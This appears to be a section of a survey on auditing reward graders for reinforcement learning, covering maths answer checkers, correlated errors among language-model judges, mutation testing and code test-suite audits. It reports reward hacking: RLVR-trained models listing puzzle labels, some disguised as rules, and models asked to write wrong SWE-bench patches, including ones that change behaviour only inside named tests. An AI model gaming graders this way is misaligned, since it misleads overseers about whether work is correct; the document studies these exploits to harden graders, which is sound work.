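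The audit started from 4,990 reference answers. Three collections of maths problems supplied 2,990, and Xin generated the other 2,000, partly because sets and intervals made up only 0.1% of the collections' answers. A program then applied 43 transformations in 14 groups, such as adding a full stop, writing a fraction with a different LaTeX command, or changing a whole number by 1. Each transformation determined the right verdict, so nobody had to label a response. Each check ran in its own process with a five-second limit, and the four checkers produced 307,420 verdicts.

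The results for rewrites that preserve the meaning were as follows:

| Checker | Accepted, of all rewrites | Returned a verdict | Accepted, of those with a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| String normaliser | 95.2% | 100% | 95.2% |
| Three-step cascade | 87.3% | 87.3% | 100% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX | 79.9% | 100% | 79.9% |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions | 53.8% | 100% | 53.8% |

The cascade never rejected a correct rewrite. All of its failures were parser crashes, and it returned no verdicts on sets or on unreduced fractions such as 12/36. An engineer can fix the cascade by catching or preventing parser errors, whereas fixing Math-Verify's rejections requires better rules for comparing answers or normalizing them first.

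The cascade's perfect record in the last column covers only correct responses. When answers were off by one, it rejected all 1,081 with a reference below 10,000 and accepted all 206 with a reference of 10,000 or more. The other three checkers rejected all of the off-by-one answers. The cascade's overall false-acceptance rate was 16.0%, but this depends on the share of references that are 10,000 or more, and could range from 0% to 100% on other datasets.

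Xin attributes the false rejections mainly to whitespace and punctuation, which accounted for 93.0% of the failures of Math-Verify's default configuration and 74.1% of those of its plain configuration. Both configurations accepted a LaTeX fraction but rejected the same fraction followed by a line break. Earlier accounts had attributed the failures to the difficulty of parsing LaTeX, which is a harder problem than removing a trailing full stop.

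However, the 93.0% is so high largely because the audit contained so many whitespace and punctuation tests. These made up about half of the rewrites that Xin gave to that configuration (15,704 of 31,266), and it rejected 37.2% of them. It rejected 37.5% of the rewritten sets, but there were only 634 of those. A policy that often writes sets and seldom ends with a full stop would trigger a different mix of failures. Xin acknowledges that real model outputs do not contain the 43 changes in equal proportions, and did not measure the effect on training.

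The ranking of the checkers also depends on the sample. Without the generated answers, acceptance ranged from 57.5% to 88.3%, a spread of about 31 points instead of 41, and the cascade moved slightly ahead of the string normaliser. Xin writes that the order stayed the same, which is true only of the two Math-Verify configurations. Changing only a checker's configuration can still make it reject many correct answers.

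### What counts as a defect

A tester has to decide which forms of answer a checker was supposed to handle before calling a rejection false. Xin records these decisions in a contract matrix, a table with a row for each group of transformations and a column for each checker. A checker's score includes only the groups listed as supported for that checker. Xin reports results for the other groups separately and does not count them as defects.

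Models often put a final answer in a LaTeX box so that software can find it. Math-Verify's default configuration accepted 75.1% of boxed answers, the plain configuration accepted 8.0%, and the string normaliser accepted none. The normaliser is meant to compare answers that other code has already extracted, so testing it on boxed answers is a misuse. Math-Verify's default configuration also accepted every answer in scientific notation, while the normaliser accepted none.

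The contract noticeably affects the headline acceptance rates. Xin left sets and unreduced fractions out of the string normaliser's score because it is not advertised as handling them. The normaliser rejected all 2,696 of those rewrites. Counting the excluded rewrites would lower its acceptance rate from 95.2% to about 87%, level with the cascade, and that of Math-Verify's plain configuration from 53.8% to about 42%. Xin calls the contract a judgement and published the matrix so that others can dispute it.

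The right contract depends on who is testing the grader. A library maintainer wants to know whether the code does what its documentation says, and Xin's matrix shows this. A team training a model needs to know whether correct responses are rewarded. If the prompt allows 12/36 and the normaliser rejects it, a correct response goes unrewarded, even though the normaliser never supported such fractions. The team should therefore test the whole chain from prompt to reward, using the set of answers the prompt permits as its contract. It can narrow that contract by telling the model to reduce fractions, which is often easier than extending the checker.

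### Renaming the problem

A test can also keep the response fixed and change the task, whereas the tests so far have changed only the response. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) did this in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* to detect models that list labels on logic problems instead of finding a rule.

In these problems, a model reads descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and has to write a logical rule that separates the two groups. A good rule might be that a train goes east if it has a red car. The usual grader checks only whether the labels are correct, so it also accepts a response that just states that train 0 goes east and train 1 does not.

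Helff and colleagues grade each response twice, first against the original problem and then against a version in which a program has renamed every train and car but left properties such as colour and length unchanged. The rule about red cars still works, but the response about train 0 fails because no train has that name any more. They call a response a shortcut if it passes the first check and fails the second.

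Each model received 1,000 problems. GPT-5 produced 4 shortcuts and the much smaller GPT-5 nano produced 368, half of them on the hardest quarter of the problems. GPT-5 mini produced none at its lowest reasoning setting, 32 at the middle one and more than 80 at the highest. The models trained without RLVR, such as GPT-4o, produced none. Some of the shortcuts were disguised. One GPT-5 response looked like a general rule, but its condition listed individual cars by name. A filter that looked for bare lists of labels would have missed it, whereas renaming catches both bare lists and disguised ones.

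The paper concludes that only models trained with RLVR take shortcuts. The results fit that conclusion, but RLVR did not always lead to shortcuts. Two Olmo 3 models from the Allen Institute for AI were trained with RLVR and took none, while Olmo 3.1, which trained for longer, took 13. Helff and colleagues also had to assume how OpenAI trained its models.

The training experiment is better evidence about the cause. It compared two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model, each trained for about 500 steps, one with the usual grader and one with the renamed problems built into the grader. In the first run, the two scores rose together until about step 250. The usual grader's score then kept rising while the score on renamed problems levelled off, and they ended about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. In the second run, the gap stayed near zero.

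The near-zero gap shows that the second model did not learn to exploit names. But the gap is measured with the renaming check itself, so it cannot rule out shortcuts that survive renaming. For example, a response could list every eastbound train by the colour and length of all its cars. Renaming would not change these descriptions, so the response would pass both checks without stating a general rule, unless the grader also limited rule length. Each relation of this kind removes one family of exploits, which the tester has to think of first.

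### Properties written by AI agents

Thinking of properties is the slow part, and AI agents can do some of it. *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, 2025) presents an agent that reads a Python module and its documentation, proposes properties, writes Hypothesis tests and runs them. When a test fails, the agent decides whether the code or the property is at fault, then writes a bug report or revises the test. Its instructions are to test only explicit claims about what the code does.

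The agent ran on 100 popular Python packages and wrote 984 bug reports, at $5.56 each. Two of the researchers reviewed 50 of them and judged 56% to be valid bugs and 32% to be worth sending to the maintainers. Of the 21 reports that an automatic ranking scored highest, 18 were valid. One confirmed bug was in NumPy, Python's main numerical library, where a function that should return only non-negative random numbers sometimes returned negative ones. Another was a colour code with a missing closing bracket.

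These numbers are approximate. The 50 reports came from the top 80% by an earlier automatic score, so the share of valid bugs among all 984 is probably lower and the paper's estimate of $9.93 per valid bug is probably too low. The reviewers also often disagreed before discussing the cases. But the agent used Claude Opus 4.1, a model from August 2025, and newer models are much better at programming.

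Many of the wrong reports had the same cause as Xin's contract problem. For example, the agent reported that a function for calculating Easter sometimes returned a date that was not a Sunday. The maintainers replied that this was intended, because the function can also use the older Julian calendar. An agent that tests a grader will constantly face such questions. It can generate hundreds of ways to write one half, but it can't tell from the code alone whether the grader should accept 50%. A team can answer this in advance by listing the acceptable forms of answer and giving the agent that list along with the code.

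Maaz and colleagues tested general software. A grader may be easier to test in one respect, because answer checkers are small and the six properties above are already most of what the agent would have to discover. The agent would mainly contribute transformations that nobody on the team had considered.

### Adding coverage guidance

Property-based testing works poorly when valid inputs are rare and hard to build. A coverage-guided search can help, because it keeps the inputs that get furthest and mutates them. *Coverage Guided, Property Based Testing* (Lampropoulos, Hicks and Pierce, 2019) combines the two in a tool called FuzzChick, which mutates structured values instead of raw bytes. If a test needs a sorted list and FuzzChick has 1, 3, 2, 4, it might change the 2 to a 5. The sorted part at the start of the list is now longer, so the code that checks the order runs for one more step, and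 FuzzChick keeps the new list to mutate again.

They tested it on a simulated computer that must not leak secret data. The property compares two runs that differ only in their secrets, and an observer who cannot see the secrets should not be able to distinguish them. Two random machine states almost never match in all their public parts. Of 200 million pairs from an ordinary automatic generator, only about 5,000 got as far as the actual test. The team planted 20 faults, one at a time, and gave each method an hour per fault:

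| Method | Faults found within an hour |
|---|---|
| Automatic generator, no coverage | 8 of 20 |
| FuzzChick | 19 of 20 |
| Generator written by experts | 20 of 20, each within 10 milliseconds |

Coverage guidance made up for much of the weakness of a poor generator, but a good generator was thousands of times faster. The expert generators for this machine and a more complex one took one person most of a year, so coverage guidance may be most useful for graders whose valid inputs are hard to construct, such as long sequences of tool calls. Python users can try it with little extra work, because HypoFuzz runs existing Hypothesis tests with coverage guidance.

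The two methods can also be combined the other way, by adding properties to a fuzzer that looks only for crashes. In *Investigating Metamorphic Fuzz Oracle Enhancement via Large Language Models*, Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined 1,068 harnesses from Google's public fuzzing service and found that only 18.9% checked whether the program's results were right. They then had language models write metamorphic relations for ten widely used libraries and add them to the harnesses as assertions. The models wrote 3,475 relations, of which 77.3% were applicable, and these yielded 6,228 working harnesses. In three-hour campaigns, the new harnesses covered 18.7% more code transitions on average than the originals and triggered 1,528 distinct failures, compared with two for the originals.

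Most of those failures have not been confirmed as bugs. Only 62 were memory errors, which are almost always real faults. The other 1,466 were violations of the new assertions, and the paper does not report how many came from mistakes in the relations. Many probably did, because the researchers had already thrown out about 4,300 harnesses that failed far too often, and the one case they examine in detail was a false alarm.

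That case concerns a library that reads YAML, a format for configuration files. A model had proposed the relation that adding whitespace to the end of a file should not change its contents. The harness reported 141 violations, all of them false alarms, because YAML has a kind of text block in which trailing whitespace can be part of the text. ChatGPT then revised the relation to exclude the example it had been shown, and the next campaign produced 162 more false alarms of other kinds.

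Trailing whitespace is also the harmless change that caused most of the false rejections in Xin's audit. A rewrite that preserves the meaning of a fraction can change the meaning of a configuration file, so testers need to check a list of rewrites before reusing it for another grader. If an engineer assumed that trailing whitespace never matters in YAML files, and made the grader strip it before comparing them, the fix would cause a false acceptance.

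## What does comparing two graders reveal?

In differential testing, the tester gives the same input to two programs that are supposed to do the same job, and examines only the inputs on which they disagree. A disagreement means that at least one program is wrong or that the two follow different specifications. Unlike a property test, this method doesn't need a rule that determines the right verdict, and the YAML case shows how easily a tester can get such a rule wrong.

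### How compiler testers use disagreement

McKeeman (1998), in *Differential Testing for Software*, described the method after several years of using it on C compilers at the computer maker Digital. A generator wrote random C programs, several compilers translated each one, and a harness ran the compiled programs and compared their output, so nobody had to work out what a random program should print. Usable compilers rarely disagree, so the team could run millions of tests and examine only the disagreements.

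Random characters seldom got past the part of the compiler that reads individual symbols. McKeeman therefore built seven levels of generator, ending with one whose programs compiled, ran and printed enough to reveal a difference. When the compilers produced different results, the harness shortened the program by deleting statements and simplifying constants for as long as the difference remained. A typical program shrank from 500 or 600 lines to a few, often after 10,000 or more compilations. The method exposed new bugs every day, most of them in the compilers Digital was using for comparison.

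Two correct compilers can also disagree, because the C standard leaves some choices open, such as the order in which a program evaluates a function's arguments. Csmith, the program generator presented in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011), is designed to avoid this problem. The standard has 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and 52 kinds that it leaves to the compiler, and Csmith generates only programs whose output depends on none of them. Any difference in output is then a compiler bug, and with three or more compilers, those in the minority are probably the faulty ones.

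In three years, Csmith found more than 325 previously unknown compiler bugs. Every compiler the team tested crashed on some valid programs. Each also silently mistranslated others, and this kind of error, like a grader's false acceptance, causes no crash. For example, one version of GCC, a widely used compiler, turned a test of whether 1 is greater than 255 into code that returned true.

A grader's specification is the task's instructions, which are usually much vaguer than the C standard. If a prompt does not mention reducing fractions, one checker may accept 12/36 and another may reject it without either having a bug. A tester can follow Csmith and generate only responses whose correctness the instructions clearly settle, or include unclear ones and separate them from the clear ones afterwards. When the task is to write code, a tester can compare the submitted program with a reference program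 instead of comparing two graders.

### Ray's faulty and strict graders

Ray applied differential testing to graders by writing both sides of the comparison. The faulty maths grader accepts a response if the first number in it is correct. The faulty tool-call grader checks only that the required fields are present. The faulty code grader runs only the tests that the model can see, and also accepts a program that merely prints the expected text. Each has a strict counterpart without these faults. A fuzzer then altered answers in known ways, so Ray knew which responses were correct. The results are averages over ten random samples:

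| Task | Wrong responses per sample | Correct responses per sample | Faulty grader's false-acceptance rate | Strict grader's false-acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 120 | 80 | 83% | 0% |
| Tool calls | 500 | 0 | 87% | 0% |
| Code | 100 | 0 | 56% | 0% |

Ray planted the faults and also wrote the alterations that trigger them, so the high rates do not show how often real graders err. The tasks are also small, such as simple arithmetic, sending an email or reversing a string. The strict graders' rate of zero shows only that they accepted none of the wrong responses the fuzzer generated. For tool calls and code, the samples contained no correct responses, so these results cannot distinguish a strict grader from one that rejects everything. A separate test of the code graders did include correct responses. The strict grader accepted the 4 correct programs and rejected the 16 wrong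 ones, while the faulty grader accepted all 20.

Ray also added the strict checks one at a time. For maths, requiring a marked final answer cut the false acceptances from 100 of 120 to 28, rejecting contradictory answers left them at 28, and tightening the numerical tolerance removed the rest. For code, refusing printed text as evidence cut them from 55 of 100 to 26, and hidden tests removed the rest. Tool calls needed more steps:

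| Check added | Wrong tool calls accepted, of 500 |
|---|---|
| Required fields only | 437 |
| Tool name | 374 |
| Argument values | 187 |
| No extra fields | 124 |
| No repeated fields | 62 |
| Nothing outside the JSON message | 0 |

The order of the checks matters because each one can remove only the errors that earlier checks left. The contradiction check removed no errors from the maths grader, but it might have removed many if Ray had added it first.

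Disagreements can also guide the search. Ray kept the responses that the faulty grader accepted and the strict one rejected, and mutated them further. After one round, the share of such responses rose from 51% to 100% for maths responses, from 89% to 100% for tool calls and from 53% to 100% for programs, so small changes to an exploit usually produced another exploit.

A search that received only the faulty grader's verdicts found an exploit within two queries in 94 of 100 maths trials and 98 of 100 tool-call trials, and within four queries in every trial. But the search drew from a fixed pool of response templates, so the result mainly reflects how many exploits the pool contained. If the pool resembled the earlier tool calls, of which the faulty grader accepted 87%, at least one of two random draws would succeed about 98% of the time (1 − 0.13²). A policy writing free text might need far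 more attempts.

Ray then let two simple optimisers pursue the reward. Template search keeps the templates that earn the most, mutates them and repeats. The other optimiser is a miniature version of reinforcement learning, which gives each template a probability and raises the probability of those that earn rewards. With the faulty graders, both ended with high rewards for mostly wrong responses:

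| Optimiser | Task | Average reward | Share that the strict grader accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template search | Maths | 0.97 | 0.15 |
| Template search | Tool calls | 1.00 | 0.15 |
| Miniature reinforcement learning | Maths | 0.97 | 0.17 |
| Miniature reinforcement learning | Tool calls | 1.00 | 0.18 |

When the strict graders supplied the reward, the share of responses they accepted rose to between 0.76 and 0.92. Reward and measured correctness matched exactly in those runs because the same grader produced both numbers. The experiment shows that rewarding a planted fault is enough to spread it, but it does not estimate how often a language model would find one.

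The most realistic test used existing software. Ray gave 100 maths responses, 40 of them correct, to Math-Verify and to a checker built on SymPy, a Python algebra library. Both accepted all 40 correct responses. Math-Verify also accepted 10 of the 60 that Ray counted as wrong. All 10 contained the right number in a sentence but lacked the final-answer marker that Ray's rules required. A third program, the JSON validator jsonschema, rejected all 80 wrong tool calls, but only because it could not parse any of them.

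### Sorting the disagreements

A disagreement does not show which grader is wrong. Someone has to compare the response with the task's instructions and decide. Three disagreements between maths checkers have three different explanations:

| Correct answer | Response | Accepts | Rejects | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10,001 | Three-step cascade | Math-Verify | False acceptance by the cascade |
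| −4ni | −4in | o3, a language-model judge | SymPy-based checking | False rejection by the SymPy-based checker |
| Any number | The right number in a sentence, with no marker | Math-Verify | Ray's strict grader | Depends on whether the prompt required a marker |

The top row is the tolerance fault in the example checker. Comparing the checker with Math-Verify exposes it even if nobody suspects the tolerance rule, as long as the tester tries an answer of 10,000 or more. In the bottom row, the team has to settle the specification before it changes either grader. Math-Verify falsely accepted the answer if the prompt asked for a marker; otherwise, Ray's grader falsely rejected it.

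In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) sampled 200 answers, such as matrices, sets and piecewise functions, on which Math-Verify and OpenAI's o3 model disagreed. Math-Verify alone accepted 100 of them, and o3 alone accepted the other 100. Two annotators labelled each answer and gave the same definite label to 168, with 75 labelled equivalent to the reference and 93 not equivalent. Of these 168, o3 graded 158 correctly and Math-Verify graded the other 10 correctly.

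These totals imply that Math-Verify made between 83 and 91 false acceptances and between 67 and 75 false rejections. The sample contains equal numbers of each kind of disagreement by design, so it does not show which kind is more common. The annotators disagreed or were unsure about the other 32 answers. Some of those probably reflect an unclear specification, and others may involve difficult maths. The sample also excludes every answer on which both graders were wrong, so o3's score of 94% is not its overall accuracy.

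Reading every disagreement can be impractical. Gupta and Joshi note that two configurations of Math-Verify disagreed on half of the correct rewrites in Xin's audit. Grouping the disagreements by the kind of alteration helps, since one fault keeps producing the same disagreement until someone fixes it.

The direction of a disagreement also helps, as results from Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, illustrate. They ran several checkers on 750 responses to problems chosen because their answers are hard to check. The published percentages imply these approximate counts for two of the checkers, one from the training library verl and one that calls Math-Verify directly:

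| Checker | Correct responses accepted, of 386 | Wrong responses accepted, of 364 |
|---|---|---|
| verl's math_verify module | 264 | 0 |
| Math-Verify library | 149 | 6 |

Comparing these two would produce at least 121 disagreements, and at least 115 of them would be false rejections by the library. A tester looking for the library's six false acceptances can start with the responses that the library accepts and the verl module rejects. That group contains all six, along with any correct responses that the module wrongly rejected.

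### When both programs are wrong

If both graders make the same mistake, they agree, and the comparison doesn't reveal it. For example, two checkers with a tolerance of one part in 10,000 will both accept 10,001 when the correct answer is 10,000. Compiler testers have some protection because two faulty compilers may print different wrong results. But most graders give one of two verdicts, so two graders that are both wrong about a response must agree, even if their faults are unrelated.

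How much this matters depends on how often separately written programs fail on the same inputs. Knight and Leveson measured this in a 1984 experiment, published in 1986 as *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. In multi-version programming, also called N-version programming, separate programmers write several versions from one specification and the system uses the majority output. Its advocates expected the versions to fail independently. Some also proposed testing two versions on many inputs and treating their output as correct whenever they agreed.

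Knight and Leveson had students at two universities write 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version first had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of an extensively tested 28th program. Six versions never failed, and the worst succeeded on 99% of the inputs.

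But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs. Based on their individual failure rates, independent versions would have failed together on only about 127, a difference of about 100 standard deviations. Eight versions failed at once on two inputs. Version 8, from the University of Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, from the University of California at Irvine, also failed on all of them. If their failures had been independent, the two would probably never have failed together.

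Some of the shared faults came from gaps in mathematical knowledge. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which is valid in exact arithmetic but not with the limited precision that the task specified. Others, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, handled an angle of zero but forgot the case of 180 degrees. This omission caused one version to fail 231 times and another to fail 37 times, and the first version also failed on all 37 of those inputs.

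Algirdas Avizienis, a proponent of N-version programming, and several of his former students blamed casual development and inadequate testing. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs failed less often than those in the critics' own experiments, where the critics had published failure rates. A NASA group that included one of the critics studied 20 programs developed with a method close to the one the critics recommended, and it also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

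The reply also explains why different faults can cause failures on the same inputs. Two programmers may make unrelated mistakes in code that handles the same difficult case, so both programs fail on inputs of that kind. A tester who reads the code of two graders and finds no shared bug therefore can't conclude that they will fail separately.

Redundancy still helped in the experiment. A single version failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, and a majority of three versions failed on 0.004%. If the versions had failed independently, the majority would have failed on about 0.0001%. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, add that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the extreme reliability that life-critical software needs. Graders seldom have to be that reliable, so a team with trusted labels for a sample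 of responses can measure how often two graders fail together.

### What agreement between judges is worth

Kohli (2026) made this measurement for language-model judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asking nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and Kohli counted the majority label as correct. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means both judges err on exactly the same items.

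A standard formula converts k judges with average error correlation ρ into an equivalent number of independent votes:

effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × ρ) = 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

Adding more judges with the same correlation of 0.391 would never make the panel equivalent to more than about 2.6 independent judges (1 ÷ 0.391). The panel was right on 72.0% of items, barely more than its best member at 71.8%. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

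People also disagreed about many of these items, so some of the errors may reflect unclear questions. But this can't fully explain them, because the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes on the items where at least 80% of people agreed. On a different task, where judges chose the better of two responses, it had 1.99 effective votes. Using judges from different companies did not solve the problem either. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had a correlation of 0.60, higher than the 0.44 between two OpenAI models.

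Newer judges are more accurate but share more of their remaining errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of responses. Each model chose the better response 91% to 93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

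The effect on a differential test is easy to calculate. If one grader errs on a share a of responses and the other on a share b, then

share on which both err = ab + ρ × √(a(1 − a) × b(1 − b))

Suppose that each grader errs on 10% of responses:

| Error correlation | Both wrong | Graders disagree | Wrong when they agree | First grader's errors that the comparison reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 18.0% | 1.2% | 90% |
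| 0.39 | 4.5% | 11.0% | 5.1% | 55% |
| 0.56 | 6.0% | 7.9% | 6.6% | 40% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 0% | 10.0% | 0% |

If two graders are each wrong 1 time in 10 and their errors are independent, they are wrong about 1 time in 80 when they agree. At the correlation that Hossain and colleagues measured, they are wrong about 1 time in 15 when they agree, which is not much better than a single grader. More correlated graders also disagree less often, so a team could easily mistake a short list of disagreements for evidence that its graders are good.

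These correlations come from classification and preference tasks. Two maths checkers could have a much higher or lower correlation, depending on how much code and how many assumptions they share.

### Choosing the second grader

The second grader should make different mistakes from the first, but it doesn't have to be better. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of only 0.07 between frontier judges and smaller open-weight judges, and the smaller judges chose correctly about 66% of the time. With these figures, the formula predicts that a weak judge would expose about 55% of a frontier judge's errors, compared with 40% for a second frontier judge. But the weak judge would disagree with the frontier judge on about 35 of every 100 responses, compared with 6 or 7 for a second frontier judge, and the frontier judge would be right in most of those 35 cases. A weak second judge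 is useful only if somebody can review many disagreements with little effort.

A better way to make two answer checkers differ is to have them compare answers by different methods. For example, a checker that uses exact algebra cannot share the tolerance fault. Knight and Leveson similarly note that hardware engineers study how redundant parts could fail together and change the designs to prevent it, rather than relying on separate teams to differ by chance.

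Writing a second grader used to be expensive, but The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that language models have greatly reduced the cost of programs, and that people have begun to experiment with many implementations of one specification. Two graders written by the same model may not differ much, though, since both may call the same tolerance function with the same setting. The team can ask for a particular difference, such as exact arithmetic in one grader, and then test both on responses known to be wrong. If both graders accept the reference answer plus one, this test catches the error, which comparing their verdicts would miss.

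## How are the test suites that grade code searched for gaps?

A test suite grades a whole program or patch, so testers look for gaps by searching for wrong programs that pass every test. Such programs nearly always exist, because a program can return memorised outputs for the tested inputs. Researchers therefore measure how easily a search finds one, and how many of the programs that models have already submitted are wrong but still pass.

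### Mutation testing

The classic way to search a test suite for gaps is mutation testing, which Richard Lipton proposed in 1971 as a student. The tester makes many copies of a correct program, each with one small change, and runs the suite on these mutants. The suite kills a mutant if any test fails on it. A mutant that survives points to behaviour that the suite may not check. A suite's mutation score is the share of mutants it kills. Inozemtseva and Holmes measured this score in their study of coverage.

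This function returns the largest number in a list:

```python
def largest(numbers):
    best = numbers[0]
    for n in numbers[1:]:
        if n > best:
            best = n
    return best
```

Suppose the suite has two tests, which require the answer 3 for the lists [3, 1, 2] and [1, 2, 3]. Three mutants then have three different outcomes:

| Change | Result on [3, 1, 2] | Result on [1, 2, 3] | Outcome |
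|---|---|---|---|
| `>` becomes `<` | 1 | 1 | The suite kills it |
| `numbers[1:]` becomes `numbers[2:]` | 3 | 3 | It survives, but is wrong on [1, 3, 2] |
| `>` becomes `>=` | 3 | 3 | It survives, and is right on every list of whole numbers |

The mutant that starts at `numbers[2:]` skips the second number. The suite falsely accepts it, and adding [1, 3, 2] to the suite would kill it. The mutant with `>=` only replaces the best number with an equal one, so its answer never changes and no test can kill it. Testers call this an equivalent mutant. Counting it as a gap would be the same kind of mistake as flipping the sign of 0 and expecting a maths checker to reject the result.

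No program can decide for every pair of programs whether they behave identically, so testers cannot filter out all equivalent mutants automatically. *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (2026) cites a range of 4% to 39% for the share of mutants in real software that are equivalent. Reading the code is also unreliable, since early research cited in *Cerebro* (2021) found that people misjudged about 20% of mutants. In *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (2025), engineers avoid the problem by reviewing only new tests, never mutants. Each test they see has already killed a mutant, which proves that the mutant was not equivalent. Most of the later work on graders relies on the same kind of evidence, a test that passes on the reference solution and fails on the suspect program.

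### Generated inputs and a reference program

A tester can also start with programs that models have already written and search for inputs on which they fail. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) did this in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* with a tool called EvalPlus, using HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python tasks with an average of fewer than ten tests each. ChatGPT wrote about 30 inputs for each task, and a fuzzer made about 1,000 more from these through edits such as changing a number by 1 or repeating a list item. The reference program supplied the expected outputs. For 83 of the tasks, the researchers wrote conditions that an input must satisfy, because two correct programs may treat invalid input differently.

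One task asks for the elements that two lists have in common, sorted and without repeats. ChatGPT's program sorted the elements and then converted them to a set, which does not keep their order. The original tests accepted this program, but it failed when both lists were [6, 8, 1]. With the new tests, GPT-4's pass rate across all the tasks fell from 88.4% to 76.2%. Two open-weight models that had scored no higher than ChatGPT on the original tests scored higher than it on the new ones.

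Liu and colleagues also looked for a small set of tests that would do most of the work of the full set. They selected tests in several ways, always keeping the original ones:

| Tests | Average per task | GPT-4's pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original suite | 9.6 | 88.4% |
| Selected to match the full suite's code coverage | 11.3 | 86.0% |
| Selected to kill the same mutants | 11.4 | 82.9% |
| Selected to catch other models' wrong programs | 13.8 | 78.7% |
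| Full suite | 764 | 76.2% |

Tests selected with mutants, which are made by slightly editing a correct program, caught more of GPT-4's mistakes than tests selected for coverage, but still missed over half of what the full suite caught. Tests selected with real wrong programs caught about 80% of what the full suite caught, with only two or three more tests per task. Mutants are apparently a poor imitation of the mistakes that models make.

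The method depends on the reference program being correct. Liu and colleagues rewrote the HumanEval references and found defects in 18 of the 164 originals. One, a date validator, rejected 31 December because of missing brackets. Extended tests can also be stricter than the task requires. Gupta and Joshi report that the original tests for MBPP, another set of short programming tasks, accepted 15.3% of samples that extended tests reject, but on inspection only about half of such cases were wrong.

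### When a patch differs from the reference

This problem is worse for repairs to large projects. In SWE-bench Verified, the model reads an issue, which is a bug report or request from a real Python project, and writes a patch. The reference is the patch the project's developers merged, which often settles details that are not in the issue.

In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) built PatchDiff, which uses a language model to write tests that pass on one patch and fail on another. They applied it to passing patches from three coding tools and found that 29.6% behaved differently from the reference patch. They inspected 77 of these and judged 22 wrong and 4 correct. They could not decide about the other 51 because the issues did not specify the correct behavior.

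In one clear case, a maths library wrongly rejected real coordinates as imaginary. A model's patch turned off the check in the affected mode, so the library accepted imaginary coordinates too. In an unclear case, a plotting library could not save a figure because one of its components could not be stored. The reference patch kept that component available after the figure was reloaded, while the model's patch left it empty. The case is unclear because the issue had asked only for saving to work.

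### An audit with attacking models

Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, asked models to write wrong patches that pass the tests, whereas the tools in the previous study were trying to solve the issues. The audit, first published in June 2026 and revised in November, covers 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks from two projects. The attacking model saw the issue, the tests that a fix has to pass and the first 30 lines of the reference patch, labelled as the fix it must not write. It could propose up to three patches per task.

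Each passing patch then went through a two-stage check. First, a program compared the patch's changed lines with those of the reference, ignoring whitespace, comments and one trivial difference in Python style. If the lines matched, the patch was the correct fix. Second, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a probe, a script that calls the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs, and marked the inputs that the issue describes. Rajan ran the probe twice on the reference, to discard inputs with unstable results, and once on each patch. A patch counted as an exploit if any result differed from the reference.

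Twenty-five of Claude Sonnet 4's 127 patches passed the tests, across 14 tasks. The text comparison removed five of these patches, and the probes found two more that matched the reference on every input. On three of the 14 tasks, the only passing patches were correct fixes, so 11 of the 49 tasks (22.4%) had an exploit. The 28.5% figure in Gupta and Joshi's survey comes from an earlier version of the audit, before Rajan added these checks.

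Some of the exploits were blatant. One patch checked which functions were running and changed its behaviour only inside two named tests. Another set a database's security options only when the file names matched those used in the test.

Rajan repeated the attack three times with a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, and three more times without showing it the reference:

| Attacking model | Tasks with a passing patch | Tasks with a differing patch | Tasks with a difference on an input from the issue |
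|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 14 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 31 to 33 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Sonnet 5.5, reference hidden | 22 to 28 | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The percentages for Sonnet 5.5 are averages. Across its three runs with the reference, it found a differing patch on 35 of the 49 tasks, but each run alone found one on only 28 or 29. The rate therefore depends on the attacker and the number of attempts as well as the test suite. A policy in training does not see the reference, so the 32.0% is probably closer to what it could find in one short attempt, but it makes far more attempts during training.

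When Sonnet 5.5 could not see the reference, 28 of its 91 passing "exploits" (31%) were correct fixes. When it could see the reference, only 6 of 141 were. The model named one of the correct fixes "minimal true fix". If a bug needs only a small repair, the shortest passing patch may well be that repair. The model may also have memorised some of the fixes, because SWE-bench Verified has been public since 2024. Either way, an audit that counts every passing patch from an attacker as an exploit will overstate how weak the tests are.

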